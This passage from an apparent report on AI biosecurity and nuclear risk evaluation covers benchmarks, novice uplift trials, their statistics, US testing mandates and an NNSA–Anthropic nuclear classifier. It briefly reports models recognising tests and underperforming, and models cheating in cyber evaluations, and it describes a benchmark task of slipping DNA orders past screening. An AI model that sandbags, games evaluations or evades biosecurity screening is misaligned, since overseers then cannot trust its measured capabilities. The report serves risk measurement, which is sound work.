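Scale's research lead said the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Accuracy alone does not measure uplift, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same questions. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, which was higher than any human expert who had taken it. UK AISI found that people with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. By that standard, 67% on DualChem could be an impressive score,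 but DualChem may be easier or harder than these other tests.

### ABC-Bench

ABC-Bench tests whether a model can carry out work as well as answer questions. Its three tasks correspond to steps on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. The agent designs DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, tries to get fragments past DNA order screening, and writes instructions for a laboratory robot to join fragments. Each model attempted each task ten times. A program marked the results and gave partial credit, so a score of 0.9 means a model met most of the criteria on average, not that it succeeded nine times in ten.

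For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and spent 175 hours in total. The table shows their average scores beside those of five of the eight models.

| | Fragment design | Order screening | Robot instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
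| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | refused all | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Models did best on fragment design and robot instructions, for which published protocols and manuals exist. They did worse on the screening task, which has no published instructions. Liu and colleagues conclude that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but for the screening task this can only apply to the models that attempted it.

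The models' lead is also probably smaller than it looks. Only 9 to 13 experts completed each task, and they had to write code. For fragment design, a biologist would normally use a dedicated program or work by hand, and some experts lost marks through programming errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting people use their normal tools in future. They also think early feedback would have helped the experts spend their time better.

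In one respect, ABC-Bench understated a model's ability. The three laboratory experiments described earlier, in which a robot assembled DNA from an OpenAI model's instructions, were a check on the benchmark. All three succeeded, a better record than the model had in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always test its instructions in the simulator, although it could have. In the laboratory, a person ran each script and showed the model the exact error message, and the model usually fixed the mistake at once. An attacker with a robot would get the same error messages.

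### What the scores leave out

Except for those robot experiments, none of these results measures hands-on skill. Models already did well on biology benchmarks in mid-2025, but novices who used them in the laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* got no significant benefit. A model's own score can also overstate how much it helps users with work done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help.

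Few benchmarks test whether an agent can choose and operate specialised biological software, according to RAND. ABLE is one of the exceptions.

A test can also overstate a model's ability if its questions or answers were in the training data, a problem known as contamination. This may have affected MedChemBench, a recent test in harmless chemistry that OpenAI introduced in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* On its 99 problems, drawn from published papers and patents, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the marks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports that OpenAI cannot rule out that the sources were in its models' training data. Some of the newer model's lead could therefore come from memory.

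Contamination matters more for some threats than others. A contaminated test is nearly useless for measuring whether a model can solve a new problem for an attacker. It can still show whether a model will reveal a dangerous published fact, because the danger is the same whether the model memorized the fact or worked it out. The usual remedy is to keep questions private, as Scale does with DualChem, but outsiders then cannot check them for mistakes.

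Test sets also become less useful once they are saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly. It also described many questions in WMDP, a widely used set, as closer to a science quiz than to real laboratory work. A near-perfect score on such a set shows that a model knows a lot of biology, which is no longer in doubt.

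Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. In the simplest version of the method, the information a question gives about a model's ability is p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so testers would need about 25 questions that the model almost always gets right to learn as much as from one that it gets right half the time. Many of the study's tasks were no longer informative. Recent models had improved mostly on the difficult tasks, which the researchers consider relevant to real risks, so averaging all the tasks would have hidden much of the improvement.

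Grading adds its own errors. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but guessing inflates the score. With four options, a model that can answer half the questions and guesses the rest will get about 62.5%. Open answers give a much fuller picture, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen argued in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (2024). When there are hundreds of long answers to judge, testers often give the job to another AI model. Persaud, Lee and colleagues tried this for biology in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025) and concluded that they needed a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy.

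Suppose a grader misjudges one in ten right answers and one in ten wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 82%, and one that is right 10% of the time will score 18%. Strong models therefore look weaker and weak ones look stronger, and grading more answers will not correct this distortion. The international guide therefore tells testers to compare the AI grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

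### When a low score means low ability

Contamination and lucky guesses can raise a score, but many other problems lower it, including refusals, poor instructions, broken tools and tight budgets. A high score on a sound test shows that a model can do the task, but a low score shows only that these testers did not get the model to do it with this setup. For example, no model that UK AISI tested could finish one 20-hour cyber exercise until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

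Small numbers of runs add to the uncertainty. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another ten independent tries would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. After a hundred failures out of a hundred, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which matters if an attacker can easily make many tries and can tell when one has worked.

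Testers can make a low score more convincing by using a version of the model that does not refuse requests, reading the transcripts, including easier versions of the task, and raising the budget until the results stop improving. UK AISI is trying to define the minimum budget a test needs to be informative, based on whether a model still reaches harder tasks when given more computing.

Some doubt remains even then, because models may recognise a test and perform below their ability, or cheat instead of doing the task. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. A low score alone cannot rule out a dangerous capability, even if testers repeat the test many times.

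## Human trials in a working biology laboratory

An uplift trial gives two groups of people the same task, lets only one group use an AI model, and compares how many in each group succeed. The result depends on how people use the model as well as on the answers it gives. A person may ask a poor question, overlook a mistake in the reply, or understand the advice and still ruin the sample. Most early trials assessed written plans, not laboratory work. In an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly over internet access alone, a difference that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes as non-significant. Trials at the laboratory bench are rarer, and Los Alamos ran one of the few on the public record.

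### The Los Alamos study

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their partnership on 10 July 2024. OpenAI (2024) planned to test GPT-4o, including a voice system it had not yet released, with both experts and novices. A novice would be able to show the model laboratory equipment through a camera and ask what to do. A new group at Los Alamos would lead the work. OpenAI called it the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) called it the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (AIRTAG) and said it would work to understand AI's benefits, reduce its risks and promote secure use. Nick Generous, who later co-wrote the Los Alamos case for government testing described earlier, spoke about the group in both announcements.

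The study published in December 2025 was smaller and simpler than the plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet. The ChatGPT group typed its questions, with no voice or camera, and the researchers encouraged participants in that group to use the model's "deep research" mode.

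Each participant had about three days to make harmless *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The laboratory supplied the equipment and all the ingredients. On the first day, participants had to get a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, into the bacteria. The plasmid carried resistance to an antibiotic, so bacteria that grew overnight on a plate containing the antibiotic had taken up the plasmid. On the second day, participants grew a colony to the right density and switched on proinsulin production. On the third day, they collected the cells for mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. Participants worked separately, and observers watched them for safety.

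Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day. All five ChatGPT users and four of the internet group got through the first day, but three ChatGPT users and one person in the internet group got through the second. Everyone who reached the third day completed it.

Participants who failed could try again. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two of five, but they give the total as three of five. Their chart of individual results shows that two more people finished, so three of five is the correct figure for completing all three days. The mass spectrometer confirmed proinsulin for only one of those two, which may be why the paper mentions only "one additional participant".

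| Measure of success | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished on first attempt, proinsulin confirmed | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts, proinsulin confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The chart also weakens the main result. One ChatGPT user passed all three days on the first attempt, but the mass spectrometer detected no proinsulin in the sample. Romero-Severson and colleagues define success as detecting proinsulin, so the first-attempt score is two against one.

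Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt without pointing directly to the next step. Anyone who could go no further got brief guidance before the second attempt. This let the researchers see people try more of the protocol, which is useful in a pilot, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the internet group got stuck more often and so received more help, the help would have hidden part of the model's effect. If the experts mostly improved people's prompts, their help would have exaggerated the effect. The paper does not report how much help each group received.

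In an earlier version of the study, volunteers used a multimodal ChatGPT that worked with video, audio and text. Most ended up relying on text, although the researchers had expected untrained people to do better with spoken and visual instructions. Volunteers found the interface distracting, and some disliked its voice or its frequent questions. The model was also bad at explaining equipment. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none, which confused people. ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that developers could exploit the difficulty with equipment by making models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory machines. This would also hinder students, who need the same explanations.

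Los Alamos National Laboratory's public summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (July 2025), claims more than the pilot can support. It describes participants learning to produce and purify insulin, but they made proinsulin and did not have to purify it. It also presents the findings as showing ways that AI can raise novices' skills, while Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results only "consistent with" uplift. OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice, and the laboratory paid for the study from its own research funds.

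### Why ten people settle little

If ChatGPT made no difference, the same four people would have finished on the first attempt in either group. There are 210 ways to pick four people out of ten, and in 110 of them the two groups' totals differ by at least two, as they did in the study. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 52% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and 0.52 is its two-sided p-value. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05.

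With five people in each group, a result can pass that test only if the groups differ by at least four successes, such as five against one. The study's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, was only about 14% even for a model that tripled the true success rate from 20% to 60%.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for 80% power:

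n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the model, 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For success rates of 20% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.16, or about 20 people per group. Fisher's exact test is stricter than this approximation and would need about 27 per group.

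A study this small can't provide reassurance either. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, and one out of five with a rate from about 1% to 72%, so the model could have helped novices enormously or slightly hindered them.

### What a good protocol needs

Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot was too small for statistical conclusions, and much of their paper is about designing the next trial. They want a protocol with five properties, in order of importance:

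1. It is safe. Participants handle nothing hazardous, and no likely mistake can create a hazard.
2. It is resolving, meaning that few or none of the people without the model can complete it. If most of them can, there is little room for the model to improve the success rate.
3. It is representative of what the actor in the threat model would do, with equipment that such an actor could get.
4. It is segmented into independent parts, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next.
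5. It is objective. Researchers measure success with instruments or a clock, and rely as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

The proinsulin protocol was safe, and its final check was objective. But the researchers admit that it was poor at showing differences between groups, since the internet group mostly managed it with some help. Its stages were also only partly separate, because each day's work depended on success the day before.

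The researchers think that finding a protocol that is both resolving and representative would take an immense number of trial runs. They suggest starting with one that fits the threat model and making it harder with time limits, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples. This would take fewer runs, but it would also change what the trial measures. For example, a model that is good at spotting mislabelled samples would seem more useful in the trial than it would be to someone whose samples were labelled correctly.

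A protocol can also be so hard that few people succeed even with a model, which makes the model's effect difficult to detect. If 5% of people succeed without a model and 25% succeed with one, a trial needs about 46 people per group for 80% power. If the model only raises the rate from 5% to 10%, the trial needs about 430 people per group. A much larger trial than the Los Alamos pilot had this problem.

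### 153 novices over eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the largest trial of its kind. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gives a shorter account in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Its funders include the Frontier Model Forum, which had a seat on the advisory board and gave input on the design but had no authority over it.

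Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About half were studying or had studied a biological science. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI before learning which group they were in.

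They then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory between June and August 2025, without an instructor. The task descriptions gave a goal but no method, so participants had to find a protocol, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

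The three core tasks together modeled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA into plasmids (molecular cloning), and produce a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. They also had a warm-up task with pipettes and a final task measuring RNA.

| Task | Internet only | AI models and internet |
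|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI access cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

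Active Site says the success rates are low partly because the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. But multiplying the percentages in the table gives only about 1% for the internet group and 2% for the AI group, far below the actual rates. The likely reason is that, as described earlier, people who can do one task are more likely to manage the others. A few capable novices therefore account for all the complete successes, and the average across all participants is a poor measure of what they can do.

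When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. After seeing how few people in the internet group succeeded, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The AI group did better on the trial's more detailed measures. It outperformed the other group at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it completed cell culture about six days sooner. The difference in cell culture success was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, with 80% succeeding in the AI group and 63% in the other group. However, this was one of several comparisons, and excluding people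 who dropped out can unbalance randomly assigned groups.

The researchers combined all the results in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks. It estimated that AI access multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that the effect was positive. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the planned one. The AI models of mid-2025 most likely helped novices a little, but a 2.6-fold increase, at the top of the interval, would be substantial for a dangerous task.

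### Novices at a computer

In the same month, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of novices that found a much larger effect. It covers eight sets of tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten participants with non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, each typically did one long coding task under one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

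Access to the models multiplied accuracy by about three and a half, from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios, which compare the number of successes per failure.

The AI users did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology design problem, they scored 0.53 and the internet group scored 0.58. Everyone working on that problem had received the most relevant scientific paper, so the researchers suspect that much of the models' usual advantage came from finding the right literature. The evidence is weak because the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

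The study has other weaknesses. Its sample of ten people is too small to show much about how novices differ, even though they answered many questions. Participants knew when they had AI help, and a few found test questions posted online. The large effect is still hard to dismiss, and about 90% of the AI users showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

### Why the two results differ

Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models do not explain the gap between the results. Chance alone probably does not explain it either. If accuracy without AI was exactly 5%, the computer study's interval corresponds to accuracy rising by a factor of 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 around the laboratory trial's pooled estimate.

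On a computer task, participants can submit the model's answer. The researchers found signs that many of the assisted novices' responses contained text written by a model, so the study partly measured the models' own performance. In a laboratory, participants have to carry out the advice, often over several days, and one mistake can ruin all the later steps.

The laboratory results do not fit neatly with the idea that models supply knowledge and novices fail for lack of practical skill. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, and the researchers had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and it showed the clearest sign of help from AI. Cloning begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which is computer work, and there the AI group did no better than the internet group. Joe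 Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The later reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is consistent with his account, as it traced many of the cloning failures to wrong choices of DNA.

Novices also struggle to get good answers from a model and to catch bad ones. Experts write most benchmark questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know the terms or what information the model needs. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped with a failing experiment. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think less of the models' help,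 while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Participants who used the models more were not more successful in cell culture. Either the models could give little further help, or the heavy users were not using them well. Giving half of the AI group a longer course in prompting would help show which explanation is right.

### Newer trials and older models

The UK AI Security Institute has run its own laboratory studies but has published almost nothing about them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates or comparison group, so the finding does not establish uplift. The link between interaction and success may also arise because persistent people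 both ask more questions and do better work. In the institute's study of written virus-recovery protocols, mentioned earlier, the 4.7-fold rise in the odds had a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The institute carried out some of the protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring.

Government bodies can organise large trials. UK AISI commissioned the 157-participant trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, and laboratory trials would fit that aim well.

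The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial from this autumn. Novices used either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to plan how to reconstruct a virus, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable protocol would need. Fewer submissions from the Beam group scored at all, and the group's top score was lower. This comparison can help a company judge whether its release adds to the risk from existing models, but it does not show how either model compares with the internet alone. No one tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

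No laboratory trial of a 2026 model appears to have been published. The Los Alamos study took 17 months from announcement to publication and tested o1, a model from 2024. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, more than 15 months ago, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. Its results therefore mostly reflect models from the first half of 2025 and probably understate how much current models can help a novice, though nobody yet knows by how much.

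A more serious gap is the lack of studies of trained biologists. An essay by one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), calls for pilot studies of experts to start now. These studies will be harder to run than studies of novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

### Description or statistical power

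Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for any uplift study, not just a small pilot like theirs, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because the outcomes are too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed record of what people did and which mistakes they made at each step, and they consider observations of how people use the AI as important as the numbers.

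There is a good case for keeping detailed records. Observers found the red-button errors by watching volunteers, and pass rates would not have revealed them. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues also depended on the notebooks and chat records that Active Site had kept.

But differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them. In a group of five, one unusually capable person moves the success rate by 20 percentage points, while in a group of 77 that person moves it by just over one. Random assignment spreads such people fairly evenly between the groups. Observation without a proper comparison can also mislead. In the Active Site trial, the AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the right materials about as often. An observer might well have taken the earlier requests for uplift.

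Under the Los Alamos rule for sample size, a trial would also need far more than ten people. The minimum number in the group with AI is one divided by the chance that a would-be attacker gives up after a failure, so a 1% chance would require at least 100 people. It makes sense to look for very rare successes, because someone with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure and a 1% chance of success at each independent attempt will eventually succeed about half the time. But if 100 participants each make one attempt at those odds, there is only a 63% chance that any of them succeeds. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 participants. Even then, a single success would not show that the AI was responsible unless a comparison group had shown how often people succeed without it.

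Large trials have already influenced expert opinion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

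After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but that could be because they had seen one another's forecasts by then. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed. That forecast may be too low, because they made it before the reanalysis of the cloning failures came out.

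The practical objection to large trials is stronger than the statistical one. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes uplift studies as too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests on models alone. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, between the costs of two well-known biology benchmarks, and considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

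METR therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, with cheaper tests for each new model in between. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model costs relatively little. The plan depends on companies being able to act on worrying results. They can tighten the safeguards on models they run themselves, but they cannot recall models that people have downloaded.

Despite their doubts about statistics, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a similar approach. They want one or more large trials, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps people, followed by cheap tests of those steps that anyone can run on later models. Dividing a protocol into segments, as they advise, would also increase statistical power. In Active Site's trial, about 6% of participants completed all the core tasks, which was too few to compare groups. More than 60% succeeded at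 cell culture, where a difference of 14 percentage points between groups nearly reached significance with the same number of people.

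## Nuclear testing in classified settings and the classifier that came from it

Los Alamos could publish its proinsulin trial because nothing in the protocol was secret. In the nuclear field, a company cannot grade its own model's answers to the most important questions, because many of the correct answers are Restricted Data.

The company could test the model on published physics instead, but a high score would show only that the model has learned what is already public. The most worrying model is one that gives correct answers beyond the published literature, and only people who know the classified literature can recognise that those answers are correct. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the lack of realistic information about threats also makes it hard for companies to work out how harm might occur, design tests and decide which results should worry them.

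Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) have the classified knowledge needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, which AI companies lack. But they can test a company's private model only if the company supplies it, and only the company can add safeguards to the version its customers use.

### The 2024 mandate

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 (White House, 2024) set out the division of work described earlier, in which the Commerce Department's centre (then the AI Safety Institute) leads most unclassified testing and the Energy Department leads on nuclear risk.

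Section 3.3(f)(iii) required the department, working mainly through NNSA, to seek the ability by late February 2025 to test quickly and systematically whether models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. Radiological risks involve the spread of radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, as with a "dirty bomb".

The department needed facilities for unclassified tests and for classified ones, in which testers could use Restricted Data and secret information about threats. It also had to create automated evaluations, update them regularly, and develop an interface for experts to red-team models by hand. Automated tests are quick to repeat on each new model, while experts can follow up on unexpected answers.

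The memorandum also called for technical and legal means of moving models, including open models and companies' private ones, into these facilities quickly and securely. The legal means matter because a company's model is among its most valuable secrets, and most of its staff could not enter a classified facility.

By late April 2025 the department had to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it at the appropriate classification level, so time spent moving it onto a secure network did not count. Testers were to examine the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training on selected material) or other changes that might improve its performance. The modified version is a better guide to what a state could get by stealing a model or downloading an open one.

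The department had to share its results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy allowed. By July 2025, and at least once a year after that, it also had to send the president a summary of each evaluation, a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting, and a statement on whether its test methods were good enough. None of these reports appears to be public.

Plans for classified tests on chemical and biological weapons were less advanced. The memorandum called for a roadmap and a pilot project for these tests. The roadmap had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for offensive weapons development. This is less of a concern for NNSA, which openly maintains nuclear weapons.

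### What the replacement leaves out

NSPM-11, which the White House issued on 5 June 2026 to replace Biden's memorandum, does not mention NNSA or nuclear or radiological risks in its public text. It also drops that memorandum's 30-day deadline and yearly report.

A few provisions in the White House text come close. One calls for a plan that includes an AI "test range" for national security uses, if money is available. Another directs the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI. Both appear to cover systems the government itself uses, where the main question is whether they work reliably and securely. The joint red-team exercises with companies are in a passage about protecting American AI technology from theft and attack, so they may test a company's security rather than its model's knowledge of weapons.

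These omissions do not prohibit NNSA from testing models. NSPM-11 leaves each agency's legal powers intact, and its classified annex, due by 3 September 2026, may cover testing models for nuclear capabilities. The Department of Energy page cited earlier for NNSA's leading role, *Strengthening National Security at DOE*, may be out of date. Its wording is nearly the same as that of *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, the department's October 2024 announcement of Biden's memorandum.

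The administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release by early August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is confidential and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. The public cannot tell whether NNSA has as strong a mandate as before or only its general powers.

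### A year of red teaming

NNSA began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, before Biden signed his memorandum. That November, Axios reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot was due to run through February 2025 and to cover a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had been out for about eight months by then, so at least part of the testing came too late to influence its release.

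Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public does not know whether Claude answered secret questions correctly, gave plausible but wrong answers, or refused. Anthropic later decided to build a filter, but it may have done so as a precaution or because the testers had found something.

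### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

After a year of red teaming, the two sides began work on a safeguard, an AI classifier that would sort worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. To build it, Anthropic needed to know what would worry a weapons expert, and much of that was secret.

NNSA drew on its red teaming to compile a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish possible weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. This probably made the list less complete or precise, since NNSA would have had to leave out or blur any sign that gave away a secret, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

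Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a real-time classifier. Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, so they could not simply run the classifier on real conversations and ask weapons experts to mark the results.

They got round this with synthetic data, invented prompts that stand in for real ones. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined its approach, and the two sides repeated the cycle. Anthropic says bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical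 work.

The invented prompts let each side check the work without seeing the other's secrets. But both the classifier and the test came from material NNSA had given Anthropic. A good score shows that the classifier learnt NNSA's idea of a worrying conversation, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the classifier would handle an approach that NNSA had not thought of or could not describe.

NNSA might be able to close part of that gap. It had already tested Claude in a top-secret environment, so it could in principle run the classifier there on secret examples and tell Anthropic only the score. Anthropic's account does not mention such a test.

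### What the test results imply

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not say how many prompts were harmful, but the percentages are enough to work out the share. If that share is h, the overall accuracy is

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

so h is 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. Rounding in the published figures means that it could be anywhere from 71% to 75%. A set of 316 prompts would fit everything Anthropic and FedScoop reported, with 231 harmful prompts, 85 harmless ones and 12 misses. These counts are a reconstruction, but the true ones are probably close.

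The accuracy figure depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test set. A classifier that labelled every prompt harmful would have scored 73% on the same set. With equal numbers of each, Anthropic's classifier would have scored 97.4%. In ordinary traffic, where nearly every conversation is harmless, a classifier that never flagged anything would be almost 100% accurate. The detection and false-alarm rates are therefore much more informative than the 96% accuracy that Anthropic put at the top of its announcement.

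With 231 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 91% to 97%. The absence of false alarms among the 85 harmless prompts is weaker evidence, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, or one harmless conversation in 28. This 95% upper limit comes from the rule of three. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

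Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but about 85 prompts are too few to support that conclusion.

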